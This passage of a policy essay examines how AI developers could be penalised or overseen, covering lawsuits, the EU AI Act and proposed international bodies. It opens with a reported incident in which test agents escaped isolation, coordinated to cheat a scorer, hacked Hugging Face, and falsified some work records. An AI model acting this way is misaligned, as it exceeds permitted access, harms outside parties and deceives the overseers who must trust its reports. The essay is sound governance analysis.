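An incident at OpenAI in July 2026, which METR reconstructed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), provides a test case. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity exercise in which each agent had to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some that were stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another. About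 1,200 agents used this message board, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and reject flags obtained that way. On 11 July they began an attack on Hugging Face in which about 700 agents took part. METR concluded that their main aim was to find out how the scoring program worked, and that they joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their task. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check they were trying to defeat, so they could have submitted the flags and passed.

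The agents got in with stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, and OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The harm came during a test, so a body that could punish only deployments would have had no clear mandate to act unless its treaty counted a company's own tests as deployments. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved.

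Blame is also hard to assign. The attack resulted from faulty tasks, weak isolation and models persistent enough to exploit both. Nobody decided to attack Hugging Face, so punishing OpenAI would require finding fault with its earlier decisions about how to run the test.

### What California alleges

Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the two legal claims. One is that OpenAI broke the state's law on unfair business practices by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting agents into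 other people's systems. The other is that its testing is a public nuisance, or a harm to the community at large.

The complaint says OpenAI told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

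California is seeking a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a court treated 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Courts can count more violations when the offence is misleading the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, counting each misleading communication as a separate violation. OpenAI could therefore pay more for its statements about safety than for the break-in, and that might only teach companies to say less about safety.

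Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct and a judge to order changes to the company's practices. That order would probably matter most. It would work as a safety rule for future tests, so even the most direct attempt to punish the break-in is partly an attempt at prevention.

METR saw a risk in investigations that could be used against the company. Its investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after an accident. They admit that this affected some editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Bonta's office depended less on goodwill because it could issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, and it did so in October.

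Other civil suits concern harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Florida's attorney general wants the court to hold Altman personally liable. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists strict liability among the claims. Under strict liability, the state would have to show that a defective product caused harm, but not that the company was careless.

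Lawsuits can also cross borders. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). American courts often enforce foreign judgments that compensate victims, but they generally refuse to collect foreign fines. A government may therefore find it easier to collect damages than a fine from an American company that has harmed its citizens.

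From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised product liability law will make such claims easier by extending strict liability to new software, including AI. But only individual people can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

### Could executives go to prison?

The prison terms that AlgorithmWatch wants would be hard to obtain under existing American law. The main federal hacking law applies to people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. Prosecutors would have to show that somebody at OpenAI meant the agents to break in, and METR's account doesn't suggest that anyone did.

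Criminal law sometimes punishes people for failing to prevent harm. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, because rats had got into its Baltimore warehouse and he had the authority to fix the problem. His fine was $250. Legislators could create a similar offence, with heavier penalties, for executives whose companies test dangerous models without proper containment. But they would first have to define proper containment, which would mean writing the kind of safety standard that relying on punishment was supposed to avoid.

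In 2025 Oscar Pearce, a researcher at the Australian National University, suggested in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* that anyone drafting a treaty to halt the most dangerous AI development should study the International Criminal Court. Private companies do most of this work, so Pearce thinks arms control bodies, which deal with governments, are not a sufficient guide. He recommends two features of the court: it takes a case only when national courts are unwilling or unable to, and its members have to help it gather evidence and make arrests. He also wants international oversight of companies that break the rules in one country and profit from the results in another.

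Pearce acknowledges that the International Criminal Court tries only people, not companies, and only for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. He thinks governments are unlikely to bring dangerous AI development under an international criminal court. The break-in illustrates another problem. The court's crimes normally require intent and knowledge, so a test that went wrong would not qualify, even if it killed many people.

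The court's reach is also limited. It can act only on crimes committed on a member's territory or by a member's citizens, unless the UN Security Council refers a case. The United States and China are not members, and both can veto a referral. The court would still formally have jurisdiction over an American who committed one of the four crimes on a member's territory. But in 2025 the United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor and several judges over cases involving Israelis and Americans.

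The International Criminal Court has no police to enforce its warrants. Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, visited South Africa in 2015 while wanted by the court for genocide, and Vladimir Putin visited Mongolia in 2024 while also under a warrant. Both countries were members of the court and had a duty to arrest them, but neither did. The court gained custody of Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, in March 2025 because the Philippine authorities arrested him after his family had fallen out with his successor. The head of an AI company would probably be safe from arrest at home for as long as the government wanted the company to succeed.

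### Can a government be responsible?

International law doesn't usually hold a government responsible for what a private company does, but it can hold the government responsible for failing to take reasonable care. The classic case concerns a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. In 1941 a tribunal ruled that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious harm of this kind in another. Canada paid $428,000 in all, and the tribunal also set rules for running the smelter.

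A 1972 space treaty makes governments pay for damage their space objects do on the ground, even if they weren't careless. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million towards the clean-up. An AI treaty could adopt the same rule, but governments with large AI industries would have good reason to refuse.

Without such a treaty, a victim state would have to rely on the general duty of care. Britain and the United States have both said there is too little state practice to establish a specific duty of this kind in cyberspace. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so a victim might have nowhere to sue. In September, Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, urged lawyers to work on international rules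 for AI without delay. Agreed standards would also help judges decide what counts as reasonable care. OpenAI's disclosures would help too, because no government can now say it had no warning.

### The European AI Act

The AI Act already gives the EU some of the powers that an international body might want. It applies to developers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have to test them, protect them from attackers and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office.

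| Step | What the Commission can do | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Discuss the risk, and make the company's promises binding | It can make a formal request |
| Request for information | Ask for documents and data | It can impose a fine |
| Evaluation | Test the model, with outside experts if needed | It can impose a fine |
| Request for measures | Ask the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | It can impose a fine |

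Much of the EU AI Act's enforcement for general-purpose models consists of conciliation and verification, backed by fines. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for withholding documents or refusing access to a model, even if the model had harmed nobody.

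Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer in Ireland, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and that fines are the most it can do. The first claim conflicts with the European Commission's *Article 93*, which lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But Scannell is partly right, because the main penalty for ignoring that request is a fine.

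So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had hacked three organisations during tests, both told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. The Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies by early September, and in October it asked these two about the break-ins. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both in December 2026, although the decision could slip to January. By then, at least five months will have passed since the attack on Hugging Face.

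### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models that a company has not yet put on the market or into service, but it doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. The drafters apparently didn't consider a test that was supposed to stay in the laboratory but got out.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the German think tank cep, Anselm Küsters concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Apollo Research argues for a narrower exemption, under which the Act would apply once a company deploys a system, even if only its own staff use it. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that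 this gave companies too little legal certainty. He thinks the law would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover escaped models.

A Commission official later told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) more clearly that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but will if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. This position may be enough to justify a fine, but it is an odd safety rule because the duty to prevent an escape would begin only after the escape.

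Bloomberg's sources describe a more promising approach, which treats the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI would then be at fault for how it prepared the test, whatever the agents did afterwards. It may also have a weaker defence for the model it had already released, since the exemption covers only work done before a model reaches the market.

### When the penalty comes late or not at all

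OpenAI's announcement made it easy to establish whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. A developer that kept quiet would be harder to identify, especially if its agents had tampered with the evidence. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the records it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Finding the cause takes longer. According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation of an AI agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months. Strict liability would avoid some of that work, because the court would not have to decide whether anyone had been careless. The court would still need reliable records linking the agents to their developer, and somebody has to require companies to keep those records before an accident happens.

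Attribution gets harder when a developer has published the model. Suppose one company releases a model for download, a second group removes its safety training, and a third person uses the result to attack a hospital. The attacker is the most to blame but may be impossible to find or unable to pay. A law could hold the original company responsible for misuse that it should have foreseen. The AI Act takes a step in that direction. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) explains that the Act frees open-source developers from many duties unless their model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. But a recall would achieve little once other people had copies, and a developer with no sales or property in Europe could refuse to pay a fine.

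Some damages would be too large for any company to pay. In the earlier example based on Shavell's work, a company had $1 billion and expected to lose only $1 million from a risk whose expected damage was $50 million. Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap, as it does for oil tankers, although insurers won't cover unlimited losses. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed another remedy in 2024. When a small accident shows that a company risked a much larger one, the court would add punitive damages, an amount beyond compensation, to reflect the larger risk.

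Suppose the same carelessness has a one-in-ten chance of causing a minor break-in. Extra damages of $490 million for each break-in would add the missing $49 million to the company's expected loss, and the company could afford them. If the chance were one in a hundred, the extra damages would have to be $4.9 billion, again more than the company has. Weil's proposal therefore works best when frequent minor accidents precede serious ones. OpenAI's 80 reported losses of control suggest that some AI risks come with such warnings, but an engineered virus might come with none.

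No payment can reverse the release of such a virus. Supporters of penalties reply, fairly, that the threat is meant to prevent the release, but it changes the behaviour only of people who think the harm might really happen to them. CBS News reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The laws California is using were in force all that time, and OpenAI still ran the test with isolation that failed. One accident can't show that these laws have no effect, because nobody can count the accidents they prevented. Governments could also fine companies for dangerous tests before anyone got hurt, but they would need inspectors to find those tests.

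A company's home government may also protect it. In the United States, though, California and Florida have sued OpenAI without waiting for the federal government. A Chinese provincial government would be less likely to sue a developer against Beijing's wishes. Foreign regulators have to worry about retaliation. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

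Before the AI Act's new powers began, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The AI Office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance, and 38 on AI safety. It can investigate a few large developers with that staff, but it would struggle if Washington encouraged those developers to resist.

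### When the reward outweighs the penalty

Companies can behave well without formal penalties if they care enough about other people's disapproval. A norm of use is a shared expectation about how people may use a technology, such as the taboo on poison gas. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that whether norms can work on their own depends on the kind of problem they have to solve.

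A norm is enough when AI developers only need to coordinate. For example, they may all be happy to publish their safety tests in the same format, and once most of them do, nobody gains by using another. But in a race, each company does better by cutting corners, whatever its rivals do, although all of them would prefer that nobody did. Emery-Xu and colleagues think norms alone may not hold in such a race, and that governments may need explicit rewards and sanctions.

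Disapproval is less likely to deter a company from rushing when the prize is larger. Suppose two developers each earn 10 if both are careful and 5 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 14 and the careful one earns 2. To keep both careful, disapproval would have to cost a rushing company more than 4. If AI becomes more valuable and a company that rushes alone earns 30, that cost would have to exceed 20, but customers and colleagues have no reason to disapprove five times as strongly. Fines can have the same weakness. The AI Act bases its maximum fine on last year's sales, while a company in a race may be motivated by much larger future profits.

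Emery-Xu and colleagues use the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California as an example of what norms can do. Biologists had paused experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, and at the conference they agreed on safety measures that shaped later standards in the field. But the main penalty for violating these norms was other scientists' disapproval. This could not restrain people who didn't care about it, and in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced that he had helped create gene-edited babies.

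Emery-Xu and colleagues see national rules on deployment as promising, but less so in a race, where each government worries that strict rules will hold back its own companies. This is a reason to act earlier, at the training stage, where there are fewer developers to watch than users because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. They also point out that companies are easier to punish than governments. Even a country with no leading AI developer can fine a multinational, whereas governments are known for breaking treaties. But as governments realise how far companies have got ahead of them, they may build frontier models themselves, and a foreign regulator would find it much harder to fine a military than a company.

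## What powers would the proposed AI bodies have?

Governments that fear holding back their own companies might accept strict rules if their rivals had to accept them too, and an international body is the obvious way to arrange that. *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 review by the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, sorted 49 proposals into seven models by what each institution would do. Few of the models could do all three of the main jobs in this debate: preventing harm, verifying promises and punishing breaches.

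| Model | Example from another field | Prevents harm? | Verifies? | Punishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | The UN's climate panel | Only by warning | No | No |
| Building political consensus and norms | The G7 | Through shared expectations | No | By disapproval |
| Coordinating policy and regulation | The civil aviation organisation | Through common rules | Often, by reviewing governments | Sometimes, through members' markets |
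| Enforcing standards or restrictions | The nuclear agency | Through bans, licences and export controls | Yes | Rarely by itself |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | The Financial Stability Board | By limiting the damage | It watches for warning signs | No |
| Joint research | CERN, the physics laboratory | If it replaces a race | Only its own projects | By exclusion |
| Sharing benefits or access | Gavi, which funds vaccines | By rewarding good conduct | Sometimes, as a condition | By withholding the benefit |

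The models' names are a poor guide to their powers. Most of the tools in the "enforcement" group, such as licences, registers and inspections, prevent harm or verify compliance. The review puts the Financial Action Task Force under "coordination", although its penalties are among the most severe in the table. Unusually, one proposal would have the UN Security Council back an AI agency with force in extreme cases.

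### An inspectorate on nuclear lines

Many of the proposals copy the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chesterman's *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021) describes a hypothetical AI version based on a similar bargain. Countries without leading AI companies would get help using the technology, and all members would respect a few prohibitions. They would give up weapons that attack without meaningful human control and AI systems that run a real risk of escaping control. They would also stop anyone from deploying a system that nobody could trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer.

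The agency would write safety standards, share information about rogue systems and receive emergency notices from governments. The notices are modelled on a 1986 treaty that governments adopted after the Soviet Union was slow to admit the Chernobyl disaster. Chesterman expected governments to accept a similar duty soon after the first true AI emergency, if not before. The Hugging Face break-in, which may not count as such an emergency, has so far led to declarations but no such treaty.

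Chesterman gives his proposed agency little power to punish. He notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has about 2,500 staff, less than a quarter as many as Tokyo's fire department, and relies on the Security Council in extreme cases. He accepts this weakness because "stricter laws would have fewer adherents; more robust institutions fewer members."

Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, suggested a much smaller start in July 2026. British and American government institutes already test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the developers, and Accascina asks why the other 191 UN members should go without that assurance. He would build a small evaluation unit from existing UN resources, such as its computing centre, and invite the developers to extend their agreements to it. The UN could probably do this within months if the developers were willing.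 However, the unit would see only what the developers chose to show it, and it could not require them to fix anything.

### A treaty that restricts development

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superintelligence (AI much better than people at every mental task) with methods like today's would lead to human extinction. The book's website has a draft treaty to prevent this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a revised version in November 2025.

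*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval for runs above 10²². The ban would cover even models that already look old. No company could lawfully repeat the training run for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

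Before a training run between the two compute limits, a developer would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing. The agreement's technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

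If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But they would reach 10²² in 18 days, so small developers could break the duty to report without owning any illegal chips. A company that hid 1,000 chips could pass the 10²⁴ limit in about a month.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce what had once taken 27 times as many. This is a strong argument for restricting research if the treaty is to last, but the restriction would also make agreement much harder to reach, because governments would have to police what scientists work on.

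The two drafts differ on who could order an inspection. Article III of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft creates a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected countries. A simple majority could approve a challenge inspection, with no vetoes. In the November draft, the council begins with only the United States and China, and both must agree before it acts, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention makes an inspection very hard to block. Scher and colleagues say their arrangement reflects who has the power. They expect the two governments to keep checking on each other independently, including with satellites.

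The response to a suspected breach also borrows from the chemical treaty. Under Article XI of *If Anyone Builds It*, the accused government has five days to explain itself, half the time the chemical treaty allows, and the drafters think even five may be too many. The council can then offer to mediate, suggest a time limit for talks, recommend remedies, including sanctions, and take the case to the UN. If diplomacy and sanctions fail, Scher and colleagues would let countries use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, wording broad enough to include a cyberattack or an air strike.

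Under the November draft treaty, a developer that exceeds the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever it says about its purpose. This would avoid a great deal of argument. The Geneva Protocol of 1924 used the same device to identify aggressors. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the will to sign the treaty, and suggest starting with measures to build confidence and share information.

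### Certification for access to markets

In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, Robert Trager (2026) of Oxford University proposed an organisation that would set safety standards, certify the countries whose laws meet them and ask its members to trade AI technology only with certified countries. He wants it to work without international inspectors.

His main model is the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body that the G7 created with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. The task force writes rules and assesses whether governments apply them. It puts countries that fall short on a grey list and the worst on a black list. Members must then make their banks take extra care over dealings with blacklisted countries. A bank that fails to do so risks fines in the billions and the loss of its access to dollars, so many banks stop doing business there. The task force does not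 fine anyone itself, and most of the penalty comes from banks withdrawing.

The Financial Action Task Force has been effective by the standards of international organisations. Its membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have committed to its rules. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP. Shlomit Wagman, who spent years designing and evaluating the standards, argued in Fortune (2026) that they changed behaviour without decades of treaty-making because they made evasion costly across a wide coalition. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* also cites the task force as a model the G7 could repeat for AI.

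In Trager's version, the standards might ban the deployment of models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluations, and require strict supervision when AI develops the next generation of AI. Members could refuse AI services from countries that regulate AI badly and stop selling them what they need to build it. The Netherlands could withhold its chip-making machines, South Korea its memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan their chip-making materials. Countries that met the standards would get easier access to advanced models and compute.

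The body would still need to know what companies were doing. According to *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of the article, cloud providers would look for suspicious activity on their own machines and report it, much as banks report suspicious payments. If every member imposed the same duty, no provider would have to worry about losing customers to a rival that didn't look. Trager and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2023, arguing that national regulators would be less likely than international monitors to leak a company's secrets. This is a sensible answer to the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

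Because laws are public, it would be easy to see whether a country had adopted the standards, as Trager says, but a country can pass a law and then ignore it. The task force ran into this problem. Since 2013 its assessors have graded how well a country's rules work in practice, as well as their content, and they visit the country to do so. An AI version would probably need visits too, at least to regulators.

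The task force has also been gentler with powerful countries. Its 2016 evaluation gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on revealing who really owns a company, but the task force never put the country on its grey list. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not blacklisted the country, although Ukraine has repeatedly asked it to. The task force decides by consensus, and Trager would use consensus for AI as well, with permanent seats for the United States and China in the core group.

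Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr have proposed a version that targets companies directly. According to PYMNTS's summary, countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members would together refuse market access to any developer that had not tested its models before deployment and accepted independent audits. The plan would not need American or Chinese consent, but the participating governments would have to keep out popular products that their citizens and companies might already be using, and stay united when the US government objected.

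### Standards and accident reports

In their October open letter, the scientists asked for something narrower, an international body to oversee containment standards. This request is easier to turn into a rule than most, because a standard could list which network connections a test environment may have, who may open them, and whom the company must tell if a model gets out.

Civil aviation shows how such standards might spread. A November article in the newsletter Regroup Playbook describes the Chicago conference of 1944, where the United States wanted open competition between airlines and Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. They never really settled this, but their technical committees agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. The International Civil Aviation Organization has maintained those standards since 1947, and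 they now fill 19 annexes, which national regulators apply and enforce. An AI body could likewise agree on tests and accident reports and leave export controls to other negotiations.

American pilots are protected when they report their own mistakes, as part of a wider practice in aviation of separating accident investigation from blame, though regulators still punish gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Private pressure also helps. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assuring Intelligence* notes that foreign airlines adopted American safety standards because insurers and business partners demanded them.

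Countries individually impose the penalties that back up this cooperative system. In 2015 the aviation organisation publicly warned of serious weaknesses in Thailand's regulator. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States barred them from starting new US services. Thailand reformed its regulator, and the organisation lifted its warning in 2017, although the American restriction lasted until 2025.

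The organisation's council can also judge disputes. In May 2025 it found Russia responsible for shooting down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. Australia and the Netherlands had brought the case in 2022. Russia rejected the finding and appealed to the International Court of Justice.

According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, AI governance is already moving towards a similar division of labour, in which the UN coordinates, standards bodies write technical requirements, governments enforce them and independent evaluators carry out checks. The UN General Assembly is due to discuss responsible AI on 15 December, but nobody has settled who would have power over whom.

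Governments that can't agree on any of this could begin with a framework convention, which sets out principles and a way of negotiating but leaves specific duties for later. Singapore proposed one for AI at the UN in September. The approach worked quickly for the ozone layer, where governments signed a convention with almost no specific duties in 1985 and added the Montreal Protocol two years later. For climate change, they signed the framework in 1992, but the first binding cuts came into force only in 2005. An AI body couldn't verify compliance or punish violations until governments had agreed on specific duties.

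### One unreported training run

Suppose a company in a member state spends two months training a model above the agreed threshold without telling anyone. The model has not hurt anyone. All four designs would work fairly well if the company's government wanted to act, because it could stop the run and fine the company under its own law. The table and cases below are more useful for situations where the government would rather not act.

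| Design | Who detects | What triggers action | Who judges | What follows | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | International inspectors, with tips from governments | A false or missing declaration | A board of governments | Loss of benefits, then the Security Council | The home government, or any country with a veto |
| Development treaty, November draft | Monitors at data centres and national intelligence agencies | A run over the limit or without approval | The technical body, under the US-China council | An order to stop, then sanctions, then disruption | The United States or China |
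| Market-access certification | Cloud providers and national regulators | A country's failure to apply the standards | A core group of governments | Listing and loss of trade | Any member of the core group |
| Standards and incident body | Companies, regulators and auditors | An accident or a poor audit | National regulators | An inquiry, better standards and national penalties | The home government |

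Nuclear-style inspectors would start from what the government had declared. They might find unexplained chip-hours if the company used a declared data centre, but they would need a tip to find a secret one. The case would then go to the board, which could delay it as the nuclear agency's board did with Iran, and perhaps to the Security Council, where a veto might end it. Chesterman's agency would have an extra difficulty because his prohibitions contain no compute threshold. The run would break his rules only if the model was at real risk of escaping control, which the board could debate for a long time. Accascina's unit would not even reach the stage of having a case, since a company hiding a model would be unlikely to invite the UN to test it.

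The development treaty has the clearest rule, which requires any government that discovers such a run to report it and stop it. But after two months the company would already have its model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft concentrates on training, and that controlling the use of an existing dangerous model would take more intrusive measures. Inspectors would next have to find the files, and the inspection would need both American and Chinese agreement. If the company were in a small country, the two might well agree, and few governments could resist them together. If it were in California or Shenzhen, the council would not approve the inspection. The other superpower could then only threaten to leave the agreement or act alone.

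Under Trager's plan, a cloud provider might notice the hidden run and report it, but a company that owned its chips would have no provider. Either way, the organisation would not take up the company's case, because it assesses countries. One hidden run might be bad luck, and only a pattern would show that a government was not enforcing its law. Even then, listing the country would require consensus. An AI body could adopt the League of Nations' rule of ignoring the votes of the disputing parties, but an ally in the core group could still object. LaForge and Orr's version would work better here, because its members could close their markets to the company without listing any country.

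A standards and incident body would probably never hear about the unreported training run, because nothing has gone wrong yet. It might find out from an employee, or from a later accident that investigators traced to the model. Its auditors could also notice that the national regulator had no way of finding unreported training, but that would help more with future cases than with this one.

A country can also block an international body simply by staying out of it. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that the Trump administration opposes working through international bodies on AI frameworks, though a senior official saw possible benefits in coordinating against particular threats. China has proposed its own AI organisation.

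### From a question to a sanction

Most of these designs would use graduated response, starting with mild measures and moving to harsher ones if a government did not respond. For the unreported run, the body would first ask the government for an explanation within a few days. If the company had misunderstood the threshold, it could file the missing report and the case would end. If the regulator lacked the skills to check, the body could send help and set a deadline. A government that missed the deadline would lose benefits, such as access to chips or to other members' most advanced models. Trade sanctions would come only after that.

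The idea is familiar from domestic regulation. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described it as a pyramid. Regulators handle most cases through persuasion, at the wide base, and take away licences near the top. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion works better when everyone knows that harsher measures are available. Montreal Protocol members treated Russia in much this way, combining funding with limits on its exports.

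Governments might also be more willing to impose small penalties. Withholding chips for three months is an easier decision than starting a trade war. A modest penalty that follows automatically can deter more than a severe one that nobody expects to be imposed. Members would still need severe penalties for the rare government that would accept the modest ones and break the rules anyway.

This process is slow, so a company with 1,000 hidden chips could pass the treaty's higher limit while diplomats were still exchanging letters, and a government protecting the company could use every step to delay. The body would therefore have to freeze the run first and decide who is to blame later, as the League did on the Greek border. The November draft partly allows this. Its technical body can pause an approved run immediately, and its director can tighten the thresholds for thirty days before the council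 has to agree, but neither power can stop a run at a site that nobody has found.

Members could also make a penalty automatic unless they vote to stop it, as the Iran deal did for the old UN sanctions. Trager's certificates could lapse after a serious unexplained breach unless the core group voted to renew them. An ally could then no longer protect the offender with a veto. However, if renewal required consensus, a rival could use its veto to punish an innocent country. China and the United States would have to trust each other with that power. Letting a large majority decide would reduce both risks, but each country would have to accept that the others could outvote it.

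### Would anyone let in an inspector who can punish?

People who prefer conciliation object that governments and companies will refuse entry to inspectors who might punish them. The usual remedy is to assign inspection, judgment and punishment to separate bodies, as the nuclear system does. One proposal in the Institute for Law & AI's review would also protect developers by creating an arbitration board where they could contest a public alert about their systems.

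Separating inspection from punishment gives inspectors less reason to exaggerate or play down what they see, but it is only a partial answer. Iran knew that inspectors could not punish it, but it still cancelled their access after the agency's board criticised it. Iran saw the inspectors, the board and the countries that bombed it as connected, even though they were formally separate.

Banks and governments already admit inspectors whose findings can lead to penalties. Banks admit examiners who can recommend fines because they would otherwise lose their licences. Governments admit the Financial Action Task Force's assessors, who can help put them on one of its lists, because refusing would look worse than a bad report. Access depends on whether refusing inspectors has worse consequences than admitting them. An AI body could create this incentive by making chips, cloud services or market access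 depend on inspection, and by treating a refusal as a breach in itself.

The objection is stronger when the body depends on companies to volunteer information. A developer can usually keep a near miss quiet, and inspectors won't know to ask about it. The aviation rule, which protects honest reports and punishes concealment and recklessness, suits this situation. According to Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University has suggested a compatible approach. Developers of models with serious hacking abilities would notify a regulator in confidence before release, so they could disclose a danger without revealing it to attackers.

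None of these measures would work on a government that believes an enemy will use the inspectors' report to decide where to strike. Such a government would rather lose access to chips than admit inspectors, and it would refuse them even if they had no power to punish.

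## Which powers would the United States and China accept?

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to let foreign inspectors into its AI laboratories. In September 2026 the two governments agreed only to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Both have accepted much stronger powers over chemicals, nuclear material and trade, though usually with some means of avoiding them.

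### Washington's position

According to Klare's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025), the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to control AI centrally. Many speakers at the meeting wanted formal limits on military AI. Kratsios gave the Council much the same message a year later, and two days after that the White House announced an AI agreement with China. The two positions are compatible because talks with China don't give anyone authority over American companies.

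Washington is more willing to control AI on its own than to accept international control. In June 2026 it used export controls on Anthropic's models, and in September the White House reached a voluntary accord with AI companies. The government also examines frontier models before release, but Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, notes that the examination is voluntary and the benchmarking process is classified. If an international body weren't allowed to see the tests, it could learn little from them.

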